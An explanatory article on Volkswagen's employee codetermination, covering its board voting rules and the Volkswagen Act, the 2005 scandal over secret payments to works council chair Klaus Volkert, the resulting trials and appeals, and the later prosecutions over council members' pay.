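# Volkswagen's works council scandals, the diesel fraud, and what they imply for staff representation at AI labs

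## What power do employees have at Volkswagen?

Volkswagen AG is a German car manufacturer based in Wolfsburg, Lower Saxony, and the parent company of Audi, Porsche, SEAT, Škoda and the truck maker MAN. Like most large German companies, it operates under codetermination (*Mitbestimmung*), which gives employees a legal right to take part in running the company through works councils and board seats. Volkswagen's employees have more power than this system alone gives them, because the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the shareholder votes and has its own reasons to protect local jobs, and a statute written for Volkswagen makes it hard to build or move a plant against the employees' will.

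Two scandals have tested how useful this power is. In 2005 the public learned that managers had for years secretly paid the head of the works council, the body that negotiates with management for the staff. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognizes an emissions test and lowers emissions only while the test runs. During both scandals, employee representatives held half the seats on the board that monitors the executives. Staff at other companies, including AI developers, would start with much weaker rights if they tried to check their leaders from inside.

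### Two boards and a council

An American company usually has a single board of directors, which often includes the chief executive. German law divides the work between two boards. The executives on the management board (*Vorstand*) run the company day to day. The supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*) appoints and monitors those executives and can dismiss them. Nobody may be a regular member of both boards.

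Volkswagen's management board had eight members at the end of 2025 and generally meets every week, according to Volkswagen's *Group Corporate Governance Declaration*. The supervisory board met only eight times in 2025. It appoints executives for renewable terms of up to five years.

A supervisory board has to control the management, but no one may transfer the management of the company to it, according to section 111 of the Stock Corporation Act as translated in Sandrock's *The German System of Supervisory Codetermination by Employees*. The board can veto certain transactions, which the company's articles or the board itself must specify. If it refuses consent, the executives may ask the shareholders' meeting to decide instead.

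Shareholders elect half of this board at their annual meeting. The Codetermination Act of 1976 gives employees the other half at companies with more than 2,000 employees. The board's size depends on the size of the workforce, and each side has ten seats when there are more than 20,000 employees (worker-participation.eu, 2024). Seven of the employees' ten seats must go to people who work for the company and three to trade union representatives. Only staff in Germany vote for the employees' side.

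The works council (*Betriebsrat*) is covered by a different part of the law, operates at a different level and does not involve shareholders. The workforce of a plant or office elects it, normally every four years, to deal with the employer on workplace matters. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide from Berlin's business portal, describes setting one up as the employees' choice, not a legal requirement. In a company with several sites, the local councils send members to a general works council, and a corporate group can have a group works council above that. Daniela Cavallo has chaired both of these upper councils at Volkswagen since 2021.

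The *Works Constitution Act* (official translation, Gesetze im Internet) gives works councils rights that vary greatly in strength. They are strongest on what the act calls social matters, such as the timing of shifts, overtime, holiday schedules, the principles of pay schemes and the use of technology to monitor staff. The employer cannot act on these matters without the council's agreement, and if the two sides deadlock, a conciliation committee under a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can refuse consent to hiring and transfers for reasons listed in the act, but the employer can then ask a labor court to override the refusal. The employer must hear the council before any dismissal, or the dismissal is void, but the council's objection alone does not prevent it.

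The works council has the least say over the largest economic decisions. If the employer plans to close a plant, it must inform the council and negotiate, and the council can force it to accept a social plan that compensates those who lose their jobs. The council cannot forbid the closure. It also has no vote on what the company makes or how its products are engineered. It has a general duty to see that the employer obeys laws made for the employees' benefit, but those laws do not include emissions rules for the cars the company sells. So whatever formal power Volkswagen's employees had over the diesel engines lay in the supervisory board.

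### Ten, twelve and the chair's second vote

Volkswagen's supervisory board has twenty members, ten of whom are employee directors, who represent the workforce. Lower Saxony appoints two of the ten directors on the shareholders' side, and the annual meeting elects the other eight. At the end of 2025 the state's two were its minister president, Olaf Lies, and its education minister, Julia Willie Hamburg. The elected eight included three members of the Porsche and Piëch families, whose holding company is the largest shareholder.

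The employees' side has half of the seats, but the law lets the shareholders' side prevail in a tie. The board needs a two-thirds majority to elect a chair. If no candidate gets that, the shareholders' side picks the chair and the employees' side picks the deputy. When an ordinary vote ends in a tie, the board votes again, and if the second vote also ties, the chair casts two votes. Hans Dieter Pötsch, the chair since 2015, also runs the families' holding company.

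Ordinary resolutions need a majority of the votes cast, so the outcome depends on how the state's two members vote. The table assumes that the ten employee directors vote together.

| Situation | With labor | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state votes with the other shareholders | 10 | 10 | Tie; on the second vote the chair decides, 11 to 10 |
| The state abstains | 10 | 8 | Labor prevails |
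| The state votes with labor | 12 | 8 | Labor and the state prevail |
| One of the eight elected shareholder seats is empty, and the state votes with the other shareholders | 10 | 9 | Labor prevails |

Commentators who call Volkswagen's board labor-heavy mean the third row, where labor has the support of the state government. The government is a shareholder, and it answers to voters in a state with many Volkswagen plants. In a company without such a shareholder, labor's ten seats would lose every contested vote 11 to 10.

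The last row matters in practice. One shareholder candidate withdrew shortly before the June 2026 annual meeting, and the seat stayed vacant until a court appointed Marianne Heiß at the start of September, one day before the board was due to discuss job cuts. Her return restored the usual balance without giving the owners a majority, according to onvista's *VW holt Marianne Heiß zurück in den Aufsichtsrat* (2026).

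The ten employee representatives also may not always vote together. The Codetermination Act reserves one of their seats for a senior executive, and the list of members in Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* includes Arno Homburg, who chairs the company's association of managers. If a member in that position votes with the owners, labor has only nine votes.

Appointing an executive can take up to three ballots. The first requires two-thirds of all members, which is fourteen of twenty. If it fails, a mediation committee of four makes a proposal, and the second ballot requires a simple majority of all members, which is eleven. The chair gets a second vote only in the third ballot, if the second also fails. Labor and the state together can therefore choose a chief executive without any votes from the Porsche and Piëch families. The families can do so without labor only if they have the state's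 support and the chair's second vote. Dismissing an executive mid-term requires the same majorities and a good cause.

Much of this gets settled before the full board meets. The executive committee, which prepares the board's main decisions, including those on top managers and their pay, has four members from each side and met ten times in 2025. At the end of that year, Lies held one of the four shareholder seats, so labor and the state together had five of the eight. They had no majority on the audit committee, which deals with compliance and risk management and had three employee directors, three shareholder members and nobody from the state.

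### What the Volkswagen Act adds

In 1960 West Germany turned the state-owned Volkswagen works into a stock corporation and sold most of the shares to the public. According to Lower Saxony's state chancellery, the statute that governed the sale, the Volkswagen Act, was meant to balance power between shareholders, employees and the state. The original text, reprinted by Schmid and Buhr, barred any shareholder from casting more than 20 percent of the votes. The act also let the federal and state governments each send two members to the supervisory board, however few shares they owned.

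The European Commission sued Germany over these privileges, and on 23 October 2007 the European Court of Justice held that they violated the free movement of capital. Germany then removed the cap and the statutory right to board seats but kept a veto for Lower Saxony, as DW's *Germany in the Dock* reported at the time. The Commission sued again over the veto and lost in 2013.

Two rules give employees at Volkswagen most of their power today. The first concerns the shareholders' meeting. German company law normally requires three-quarters of the capital represented for fundamental decisions such as a change to the articles, so a shareholder needs a little over 25 percent to block one. At Volkswagen such decisions need more than four-fifths. Lower Saxony has 20 percent of the voting rights, according to wallstreet-online's *CDU Niedersachsen will mit Lechner zurück an die Regierung* (2026).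 That is just enough to block a decision, because all the other shareholders together have exactly four-fifths.

In 2021, according to Volkswagen's *Supervisory Board*, the families' holding company had 53.3 percent of the votes and Qatar's holding company had 17.0 percent. If only those two and Lower Saxony had come to a shareholder meeting, the two holding companies would have cast about 78 percent of the votes. That would have been enough to change the articles of association at an ordinary German company, but not at Volkswagen.

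The rule also protects the state's two seats on the supervisory board. Since the court's judgment, the seats have been based on Volkswagen's articles of association, which grant them as long as the state holds at least 15 percent of the ordinary shares, according to the chapter on takeover law in Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*. The other owners could abolish the seats only by amending the articles, which requires Lower Saxony's support.

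The second rule requires two-thirds of the supervisory board, again fourteen of twenty members, to approve building or relocating a plant. The ten shareholder representatives are four votes short of that, so any seven employee directors can block such a plan, however the state votes. Labor and the state together have twelve votes, so they cannot approve a plant on their own either. The Reuters reporters Steitz and Waldersee note that the act does not specifically address closures, although in their reading the ten employee directors can veto any far-reaching plan that affects factories.

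This alliance does not always oppose management. On 4 September 2026 the employees and the state both voted for a restructuring they had previously opposed, and the board approved it unanimously, according to ntv's *VW-Arbeitnehmer geben viel preis* (2026).

### The union in between

IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, connects the works council to the supervisory board. The three are legally separate. The union negotiates wage agreements and can call strikes, while the works council may do neither in its own right and must cooperate with the employer in good faith. In practice, the same people move between the three bodies. Christiane Benner, who chairs IG Metall, is deputy chair of Volkswagen's supervisory board, and a second IG Metall official is also a member. Of the other eight employee directors at the end of 2025, six chaired or deputy-chaired a works council somewhere in the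 group, including the head of SEAT's in Spain, a seventh was the executive director of the group works council, and the eighth was Homburg.

The union also picks candidates for the supervisory board. In September 2026, its Wolfsburg branch named its list for the next term, which starts in 2027, including the head of the Emden plant's works council, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Emder soll in mächtigen VW-Aufsichtsrat einziehen* reported.

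This overlap strengthens the employees' position. Cavallo can negotiate shift patterns with the company's human resources chief and then, as a member of the executive committee, help decide that manager's contract. Because the careers of the managers she negotiates with depend partly on her goodwill, they have an unusually strong reason to want a works council leader who is on friendly terms with them.

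### Pay and the favoritism ban

German law tries to keep money from corrupting the relationship between works councils and employers. Section 37 of the Works Constitution Act makes works council membership an unpaid honorary office. Members do their council work during paid working hours, and in larger establishments the employer must release some of them from their ordinary jobs completely. Members keep the wage they would have earned. During their term and for a year afterwards, their pay may not fall behind that of comparable employees with a normal career in the company.

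Section 78 also bans disadvantaging or favoring works council members because of their office, in their careers as well as their pay. Section 119 makes a deliberate breach a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. Prosecutors can act only on a complaint, though, and the act allows only works councils and similar staff bodies, the employer, and unions represented in the company to file one. When management and the council's leaders are both involved in the favoritism, as they were in the 2005 affair, most of those entitled to complain don't want to.

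The rule is harder to apply than it sounds. An electrician who joins the council at thirty and leads it at fifty has had no ordinary career for twenty years, so someone has to estimate what it would have been. The employer makes the initial estimate. The electrician might have become a master craftsman or a department head, and the pay for those two jobs can differ greatly.

Supervisory board members receive a fixed sum plus attendance fees. IG Metall expects its members to give most of it away, and the candidate from Emden will hand over the larger part under the union's rules, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *So funktioniert die Vergütung der IG Metall-Aufsichtsräte bei VW*. Sandrock calls this a moral obligation and mentions complaints that not everyone honors it. Volkswagen counts all ten employee directors as independent under the European standards for sustainability reporting, even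 though the law requires seven of them to be on the company's payroll. It counts five of the ten shareholder directors as independent.

### What the supervisory board hears

Supervisory board members need information to use their votes well, and most of it comes from the executives they supervise. Section 90 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to report, without being asked, on business policy and planning, profitability, the course of business, and transactions that could greatly affect the company's finances. Volkswagen's declaration adds the company's risk situation, risk management and compliance. These reports should generally be in writing, and the chief executive must inform the chair of the supervisory board of particularly important matters without delay. Whether and when the other nineteen members learn of such matters depends at first on the chair.

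The board has to ask for any other information. It can demand a report on any of the company's affairs at any time. A single member can do so too, but the report then goes to the whole board. The board can also inspect the books and commission outside experts, but only as a body, so the ten employee directors cannot do this if all the shareholder representatives object and the chair casts the second vote. Members must keep confidential reports and deliberations secret, so an employee director who hears something alarming in a meeting is not allowed to tell the people who elected him or her.

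The law gives the supervisory board no general right to question staff below the executives without the executives' knowledge. In 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed, parliament allowed members of the audit committee to get information directly from the heads of certain central departments, such as internal audit. They must ask through the committee's chair, and the management board must be told at once. This right did not exist when Volkswagen's engineers were building the defeat device.

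## How did managers buy the works council's leaders before 2005?

From 1994 to 2005 Volkswagen's personnel director, Peter Hartz, used company money to keep the head of the works council, Klaus Volkert, favourable to management. He paid Volkert secret bonuses and paid Volkert's companion for work she never did. He also let a manager in his department, Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, spend freely on travel, gifts and prostitutes for Volkert and some of his colleagues. The regional court (Landgericht, LG) in Braunschweig tried Hartz in 2007 and Volkert and Gebauer in 2008. The fullest public account is BGH (2009), the ruling on Volkert's and Gebauer's appeals by the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest court for criminal cases.

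### A works council chair on a manager's salary

Volkert, who had trained as a smith, joined Volkswagen in 1969 and did full-time council work from 1978. In 1990 he became chair of the Wolfsburg works council, the general works council and the group works council. He also sat on the supervisory board as an employee director.

In 1991 Volkswagen assigned a four-person commission to set full-time council members' pay. It consisted of two company representatives, one of them the personnel director, and two members of the general works council, Volkert himself and his deputy. Through this official process, the commission more than doubled Volkert's pay and put him in the second-highest salary group, level with a head of division. Including his annual bonus, he earned the equivalent of almost 200,000 euros in 1993.

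Volkswagen was then in such trouble that 30,000 layoffs in Lower Saxony looked unavoidable. Hartz, who had just joined the management board, partly on Volkert's recommendation, avoided them by agreeing with the general works council on a four-day week at reduced pay. The chief executive, Ferdinand Piëch, had hired a group of Spanish managers at higher salaries than Volkswagen had paid until then. Volkert thought this unfair to the other managers and to himself, and in the second half of 1994 he asked Piëch to raise their pay and his own. Piëch referred him to Hartz, who was responsible for such matters.

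### The secret bonuses

Hartz was willing because he valued Volkert's work and wanted to keep his goodwill, which he assumed would benefit the company. But an open raise would have led others to ask for one too, so he chose an annual special bonus of a kind that normally only board members of the group's brands received. He bypassed the salary commission and did not tell the rest of the management board. An employee in the executive payroll department made the payments under instructions to keep them strictly confidential. Volkert received statements for his ordinary bonuses, as all council members did, but none for these.

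Hartz paid eleven special bonuses between 1994 and 2004. They totalled 1,950,660 euros gross and 839,005 euros net, according to the published extract from LG Braunschweig's judgment against him, *Untreue durch Zahlung einer gesetzlich nicht vorgesehenen Vergütung an Betriebsratsmitglieder* (2008). Volkert's total income peaked at almost 700,000 euros in 2002.

### Trips, cash and a contract without work

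Gebauer ran a small office that planned and paid for the works councils' events and travel. In 1993 Hartz told him to treat the steering committee of the general works council generously and above all to do what Volkert wanted. When Hartz repeated the instruction in 1997, Gebauer took this to mean there was no spending limit.

From about the end of 1995, during evenings at bars on official trips, Volkert chose which committee members could go to prostitutes at Volkswagen's expense. Gebauer paid up front, and did the same for himself and Hartz. He then claimed the money back with receipts he had written himself, which said it had been spent in the committee's business interest.

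In early 1999 Volkert met a Brazilian woman who began joining him on his monthly official trips abroad. Volkswagen paid for her flights, hotel rooms and mobile phone. It also paid for jewelry, holidays, tailored suits and an apartment in Braunschweig where Volkert, Gebauer and Hartz met prostitutes. Gebauer regularly handed out cash, up to 10,000 euros at a time, to Volkert, his deputy and the managing director of the general works council. In January 2004 he charged the company more than 105,000 euros for a private trip to India.

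Volkert also pressed Hartz to give his companion a job. Hartz gave her an agency contract that required no work from her, and she took no part in negotiating it. Between October 2000 and December 2004, Volkert wrote 19 sham invoices in her name, totaling almost 400,000 euros. He addressed them to Hartz personally, Hartz initialed them, and the employee who handled the bonuses paid them. The money went to an account in Brazil until the third quarter of 2003. After that it went to a savings bank near Wolfsburg, and Gebauer withdrew it and handed it to Volkert in cash.

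Sources differ on the sums. The court put the cost to Volkswagen of Gebauer's improper claims at about 1.2 million euros, while The Independent reported a slush fund of 700,000 euros when the affair broke. For the private expenses of Volkert and his companion, the judgment against Hartz gives 198,126 euros and the one against Volkert about 230,000. DW's *VW Corruption Scandal* (2008) gave 290,000 at the time of Volkert's verdict. According to a magazine report relayed in The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sex Scandal, Revisited* (2012), prosecutors charged the companion in 2012 with aiding breach of trust, alleging that she had received 250,000 euros under sham contracts between 2002 and 2005 and another 100,000 for travel and language courses.

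The court figures are the most reliable, but the whole practice cost more. The 1.2 million euros cover only claims Gebauer filed from February 2001 onwards, and he had been charging the company for prostitutes since 1995.

### Why no control caught it

Until 1994 council members had to submit claims for business travel to the travel expenses office, which checked them. Around the turn of that year Volkert told Hartz that he wanted to decide on his travel spending himself. Hartz then had Gebauer settle all the councils' costs through cost center 1860, an account in the executive payroll department, which reported to Hartz. The department's staff were not supposed to check the claims.

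In June 1997 two employees told Gebauer that the council's trips cost too much and that nobody could make sense of accounts based on self-written receipts. Hartz responded that autumn by replacing one of them and ordering the successor not to check the claims. The only check left was a countersignature by Gebauer's superior, Helmuth Schuster. When Schuster moved to Škoda as personnel director at the start of 2001, Hartz dropped the countersignature too and let Gebauer approve his own spending, although Volkswagen's rules required approval by two people.

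The supervisory board was supposed to monitor Hartz, but one of its members was Volkert.

Most of the spending ended because of a chance event. In early 2004 Gebauer attracted attention while drunk in a Berlin hotel. Someone reported this to Bernd Pischetsrieder, who had succeeded Piëch as chief executive, and he told Hartz to look into it. Hartz brought back the countersignature, banned self-written receipts and told Gebauer to give up the apartment. Travel costs fell by 85 percent. Hartz went on paying the bonuses and the companion's invoices, which did not pass through Gebauer's expense claims, until the end of 2004.

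### How the Škoda inquiry exposed it

The scandal began at Škoda, Volkswagen's Czech subsidiary, and at first did not involve the works council. Schuster resigned in mid-June 2005 amid allegations that he had taken bribes from suppliers and used front companies to win Volkswagen contracts abroad (Mail & Guardian, *VW faces new headache as bribery scandal snowballs*, 2005). DW's *VW Postpones Expansion Due to Scandal* (2005) reported that the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh claimed to have paid two million euros to a firm that posed as Volkswagen's Indian arm, and that Pischetsrieder put a planned factory in India on hold. Schuster and Gebauer denied wrongdoing.

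Volkert resigned on 30 June, two weeks after Schuster, citing his age. According to DW's *VW Faces Bribery Scandal* (2005), internal auditors were looking into claims that he and Schuster had been involved in a company bidding for a Škoda contract. Volkert denied any crime. His deputy, Bernd Osterloh, took over. A week later a newspaper reported that Hartz had set up a special fund for the works council and forbidden any monitoring of how the council spent it. Volkswagen replied that it had given the council money but had kept strictly to the law (Caldwell, *VW Scandal Puts Pressure on Works Council*, 2005).

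Hartz took responsibility and resigned, in July according to DW's *VW Verdict* (2007) and in August according to the Mail & Guardian. Volkswagen dismissed Gebauer, who went to a labor court. DW's *New Allegations Against VW Manager* (2005) reports that the company accused him there of taking bribes and inflating his travel claims, which his lawyer denied.

The Mail & Guardian reported that KPMG, the auditing firm Volkswagen had brought in, interviewed 100 people and found that Schuster and Gebauer had used company funds to set up bogus firms. Klaus Liesen, who headed the supervisory board's audit committee, insisted that Volkswagen's internal controls had caught many of the activities. Pischetsrieder conceded that important evidence was still missing, above all on Gebauer's spending. The courts later found that Hartz had removed the controls on the works council's expenses, so Liesen's claim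 holds up badly for those expenses.

The affair also prompted criticism of codetermination. In early July Rainer Brüderle, a leading politician of the pro-business FDP, called for its reform. Other critics blamed the cozy relationship between managers, employee representatives and local politicians at Volkswagen in particular. Lower Saxony's conservative premier, Christian Wulff, called Brüderle's attack inappropriate, though he wanted those who had made mistakes to answer for them. Wolfgang Jüttner, the state's Social Democratic leader, argued that nobody questions capitalism when a businessman takes money. Neither man was neutral, since their state shared control of Volkswagen with the unions. The employees kept their half of the board seats. Radio Prague's *Germany's Volkswagen has hired independent ombudsmen to root out corruption* reported that the company had hired two outside ombudsmen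 for that purpose.

### The trials

Hartz was tried first. Prosecutors charged him with 44 counts of breach of trust, the crime of harming assets that one has a duty to look after, according to DW. In a deal with them, he confessed and promised full testimony. On 25 January 2007 the court convicted him of breach of trust and of favoring a works council member. It gave him a two-year suspended prison sentence and a fine of 576,000 euros (360 daily rates). The trade news site Just Auto put the fine at 2.6 million euros, probably by confusing it with the prosecution's total for the payments to Volkert. The judge, Gerstin Dreyer, spared him prison partly because he had not personally benefited financially, IndustryWeek (2007) reported. In June 2007 Hans-Jürgen Uhl, a former council member who had also sat in parliament, was fined 39,200 euros after admitting he had taken part in sex parties at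 company expense.

Volkert and Gebauer contested their charges. Volkert argued that he had thought he could accept the bonuses because a member of the management board had offered them. The court considered this an avoidable mistake, since he sat on the commission that was supposed to set his pay and so knew that Hartz could not raise it alone. Judge Dreyer said Volkert had known that he received the money only because of his council office, and through irregular channels, according to The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed*.

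Gebauer argued that he had followed Hartz's order to be generous. The court did not accept this, partly because he had also benefited himself. He had charged Volkswagen for his own private trips and asked Schuster to find his partner a salaried job at a Škoda company, where she never worked.

On 22 February 2008 the court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison. It convicted him of aiding Hartz's breach of trust through the bonuses, and of instigating breaches of trust in 46 other cases. Of those, 19 involved his companion's invoices and 27 involved private costs that Gebauer had covered. Gebauer received a suspended sentence of one year.

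### What the appeal court upheld

Volkert and Gebauer appealed, and so did the prosecutors, who wanted the court to treat Volkert largely as a principal offender instead of an accomplice. On 17 September 2009 the Federal Court of Justice rejected all three appeals on almost every point. All the convictions for breach of trust and both sentences stood.

The judges dropped only the additional convictions for favoritism under section 119 of the Works Constitution Act. Volkswagen had filed the necessary complaint on 28 July 2005, but two authorized signatories, apparently from the legal department, had signed it. The judges held that the management board must itself decide whether the employer seeks prosecution in such a case. The remaining convictions rested on a general law against harming the company's assets, not on the law written specifically against favoring works council members.

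For that law to apply, Volkswagen must have suffered a loss. The defense could argue that the company had received Volkert's goodwill in return. The judges answered that Volkert already owed the company his goodwill, because a works council has a duty to cooperate in good faith. Any goodwill beyond that would have meant betraying the employees. The judges found that neither Hartz nor Volkert had wanted this, and that such an immoral aim could not have offset the loss anyway. Hartz could not have made the bonuses legal by asking permission either, since even a resolution of all the shareholders would have been void.

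The court also held that an employee director has the same duty to protect the company's assets as any other member of the supervisory board. It found that chairing the works council did not conflict with this duty in a way that could prevent effective control of the management board. That may be right as a statement about legal duties, but in practice Volkert was taking secret payments from an executive he was supposed to monitor.

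The ruling worried other companies. Quite a few of them stopped giving their council members allowances and company cars for private use, according to Rieble's *Gewerkschaftsnützige Leistungen an Betriebsräte*.

### What Piëch knew

Piëch ran Volkswagen when the payments began and chaired its supervisory board by the time of the trials. Volkert told the court that Piëch had promised him the pay of a brand board member. The court considered this disproved, and the federal judges added that Volkert had no indication that Hartz had agreed the bonuses with Piëch or any other executive. Hartz testified that his superiors knew nothing of the payments.

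According to the judgment against Hartz, he and two other management board members, "Dr. P." and "Dr. N.", agreed in 1994 to raise Volkert's salary and to grant him first-class flights, a parking space next to the board's and an expense allowance on trust. The judgment states that P. and N. had not approved the special bonuses. The 2009 ruling uses the initial P. for the chief executive, but in its account he only passed Volkert on to Hartz. If P. is the same man in both, the two accounts differ on how much he agreed to.

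*VW Chairman Ferdinand Piech appears in court* (Bär, 2008) reported that Piëch testified on 9 January 2008 and denied any knowledge of the affair. According to Just Auto, Der Spiegel had just published a letter that a former aide was said to have sent him, which raised the question of the trips. *Der Alte ist nicht zu packen* (Willeke, 2008), a sarcastic courtroom report for Die Zeit, described two hours in which lawyers and prosecutors approached Piëch timidly and got short answers. Piëch said that if anyone had secretly pocketed so much as a spark plug, he would have set his "sharpest police", the internal audit department, on them.

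After the verdict, Volkert told Der Spiegel that it was hard to imagine all this happening without Piëch. "There was little he didn't know about at VW," he said, as Just Auto quoted him. Volkert was inferring this from Piëch's reputation. He had also just received a prison sentence, and the court had rejected his more specific claim. But Piëch's denial went largely untested in court.

### What Volkswagen got for its money

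Hartz's lawyer, Egon Müller, told the court that Volkert had charisma, and that Hartz "recognized that and he bought it". He said Volkswagen could not take important decisions without Volkert's agreement. But he also described the payments as a way of stabilizing relations between the two men, which is a much weaker claim. Some reporters went further than Müller. The Irish Times wrote that the bonuses were meant to keep Volkert and other representatives voting with management, and DW reported that council members had rubber-stamped board resolutions in return, but neither identified a specific vote.

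No court identified a specific decision that the money bought. The Braunschweig regional court concluded that Hartz had bought only the "abstract goodwill" of an important decision-maker. Volkswagen would have received a return only if Volkert had made specific decisions of economic value to the company solely because of the money, and as chair of a collective body he seldom decided alone. The court in Volkert's own trial went further and found that the bonuses had not influenced his work on the council. Nor did the bonuses buy the works council's agreement to the four-day week, which came before the first bonus, although Hartz's instruction to treat the committee generously dates from the same period.

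This is weaker evidence of Volkert's independence than it sounds. The judges considered what Volkswagen had received only to establish whether it had made a loss. Proof that the company had bought a concession would, if anything, have helped the defense, so the prosecutors had little reason to look for it. Volkert argued that he had given the company something in return. Volker Rieble, a law professor who wrote a commentary on the Hartz judgment, called this absurd because a council decides as a body, so an employer would have to bribe a majority of its members.

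Because of Hartz's plea deal, nobody challenged his account of his motives at his trial. A year later, the court that tried Volkert relied on Hartz's testimony when it found that Hartz had only wanted to keep Volkert's goodwill. Neither man had any interest in proving that Volkert had betrayed the employees. Neither ruling contains a review of what the council agreed to between 1994 and 2004, such as the "5000 x 5000" employment model that Volkert helped to introduce. No one has shown that the money bought a vote or a concession, but no one seems to have investigated this closely.

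The payments may also have bought Volkert's silence. For ten years he knew that a member of the management board was secretly paying out company money against the rules, and he said nothing, though he sat on the board responsible for stopping it. The Braunschweig judges noted that Volkert's goodwill made dealings easier for Hartz himself as well as for the company. Winning over the people meant to check an organization's leaders is called co-optation, and it works without any agreement on how to vote.

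*Die VW-Affäre*, a 2009 article by Dombois on co-management, examines how far the case applies to other companies. Co-management is the practice of involving works councils in running the business. Dombois traces the affair first to Volkswagen's particular conditions and the people involved, but he also sees a general risk. A council leader who holds senior positions on the supervisory board, in the union and in politics can strike effective compromises between the company and its staff, but this concentration of power also makes the deals hard to see from outside and leaves ordinary employees with less say.

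Rieble thought the sexual details had distracted the public from the real problem, the pay. The Braunschweig court had punished Hartz for what he paid on top of the salary set by the commission, without asking whether that salary was legal. In 1991 the commission had granted Volkert the equivalent of 113,639 euros, far more than a smith in the car industry could expect to earn. Rieble considered the whole system void and warned that it would cause trouble for the council members still in office. A dispute over such salaries later reached the courts, and the judgment followed the 2009 ruling (Grambow, Bruck and Cimino, 2023).

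## Did the favored pay stop after 2005?

The trips and secret bonuses ended, but the works council's leaders still earned far more than their old jobs would have paid. Bernd Osterloh, who succeeded Volkert, made up to 750,000 euros in a year, according to the trade newspaper Automobilwoche. Volkert had made almost 700,000 in his best year. This time the company recorded the money in its accounts as salary and bonus. A commission decided on the pay, and managers confirmed it by letter.

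That made the second affair harder to judge than the first, which ended in convictions over payments that Hartz had kept from the commission. In the second, prosecutors charged four personnel managers with breach of trust. A regional court acquitted them in 2021, but the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals in 2023. Volkswagen then cut the pay of less prominent council members, some of whom sued.

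### Bonuses on top of a manager's salary

The charges covered 2011 to 2016, according to the Federal Court of Justice's ruling in the case, *BGH 6 StR 133/22* (2023). Two of the accused had been personnel director on the management board, one from 2005 and his successor from the start of 2016. The other two had headed the personnel department for Germany, one after the other. All four had represented the company on the pay commission to which Volkert had once belonged.

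They raised Osterloh's monthly pay every year from 2011 to 2015, when it reached 17,000 euros. From 2012 he earned much more from what Volkswagen called voluntary bonus payments. In all he received 3.125 million euros, according to *Reasonable remuneration of works councils*, a commentary on the 2021 verdict by the law firm ADVANT Beiten. Three other full-time council members received smaller bonuses.

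| Council member | Last ordinary job | Rank after taking office | Voluntary bonus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osterloh, chair of the general works council | Assembly worker, then repairer of faults | Upper management circle; by 2011 a pay grade for top managers | 432,600 to 560,000 euros (2012–2015), 374,000 (2016) |
| Chair of one plant's works council | Assembly worker and quality inspector | Management circle, then upper management circle | 111,400 to 159,700 euros (2013–2016) |
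| Chair of another plant's works council | Assembly-line worker | Management circle, then upper management circle | 135,300 to 141,600 euros (2013–2015), 98,000 (2016) |
| Deputy chair of a works council | Car mechanic | Management circle, then upper management circle | 81,000 euros (2013), 146,000 (2015), 101,600 (2016) |

Volkswagen sorts its managers into ranks called management circles. The four men reached them through their council careers. Osterloh entered the upper circle in 2005, the year he took over the general works council and joined the supervisory board. The deputy chair entered the management circle at about the time he became deputy and rose to the upper one less than two years later. All four passed the company's internal test for managers, but the former assembly-line worker did so more than ten years after his promotion.

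The regional court put the damage to Volkswagen at more than 4.5 million euros. ADVANT Beiten mentions five favored members and a prosecution estimate of more than five million euros, so the case may have narrowed slightly before it reached the federal judges.

### Why the regional court acquitted the managers

On 28 September 2021 the regional court in Braunschweig acquitted all four. Prosecutors had asked for suspended sentences and fines. Oppenhoff's *Compliance risk* (2022) summarized the court's written reasons for the law firm's clients. The judges thought the managers had breached their duty to the company and harmed its assets, and acquitted them only because they did not believe the managers had done so intentionally.

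Breach of trust requires intent. The court found that the first personnel director had relied on internal and external advisers who considered the pay system lawful. The two heads of personnel for Germany knew of this advice, and the system was already in place when one of them arrived. Everyone had assured the later personnel director that the system was lawful. The court concluded that all four had sincerely believed they were doing their duty.

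The court treated this belief as a mistake about a circumstance that belongs to the definition of the crime. Under section 16 of the Criminal Code, such a mistake rules out intent, even if it was careless. Someone who understands the situation but wrongly thinks the act is allowed is excused only if the mistake was unavoidable. Volkert's defense had failed that second, stricter test, but the managers of 2011 to 2016 had the support of a commission and lawyers.

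### Why the Federal Court of Justice ordered a new trial

The prosecutors appealed. On 10 January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals and sent the case back to the Braunschweig regional court, to be heard by a different chamber.

The federal judges largely agreed with the regional court on the law. A manager who grants a council member pay that violates the favoritism ban breaches his duty to the company's assets, even if the breach is not especially serious or obvious. As in the 2009 ruling on Hartz's secret bonuses, neither the owners' consent nor better cooperation with the works council makes up for it. Unlike those bonuses, the pay in this case had gone through the official process.

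The Bundesgerichtshof agreed that Volkswagen had compared the four men with the wrong colleagues, but wrote that it could not tell whether the pay itself broke the law. The regional court had listed the payments without explaining how Volkswagen graded its salaried staff, how people entered the management circles, what pay came with each circle, or how managers set the size of a bonus.

The judges also criticized how the regional court had assessed intent. It had looked only at grades and monthly salaries, and had reasoned that a raise from 12,400 to 12,900 euros a month gave one head of personnel no cause to doubt Osterloh's pay. It had left out the bonuses, which pushed some yearly totals to very high six-figure sums. The federal judges held that payments so unusual for an employee could be strong evidence of intent.

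Freshfields' *Works council remuneration remains in spotlight in Germany* (2023), another law firm's analysis, interprets the ruling as finding that the managers had evidently acted intentionally. That overstates the ruling, since the judges left the question to the new trial. The analysis is more reliable when it warns companies about legal opinions written only to support what the client already wants to do. Such an opinion does not protect a manager from prosecution.

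One of the judges' instructions for the new trial helps the defense. Investigators had compared Osterloh, who had trained as an industrial clerk, with two colleagues who had not completed vocational training. If the new court wants to use the same comparison, it must examine the colleagues' qualifications carefully. A better-qualified comparison group could raise the pay Osterloh was entitled to and so reduce the damage.

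Freshfields wrote in 2023 that it was not yet clear when the new trial would start. The Federal Labor Court recounted the affair in a March 2025 judgment and cited the 2023 ruling but no later verdict, though it had no particular reason to report on the criminal case. Prosecutors also still had a separate case open against Osterloh, for possibly aiding breach of trust, when ADVANT Beiten commented on the acquittals.

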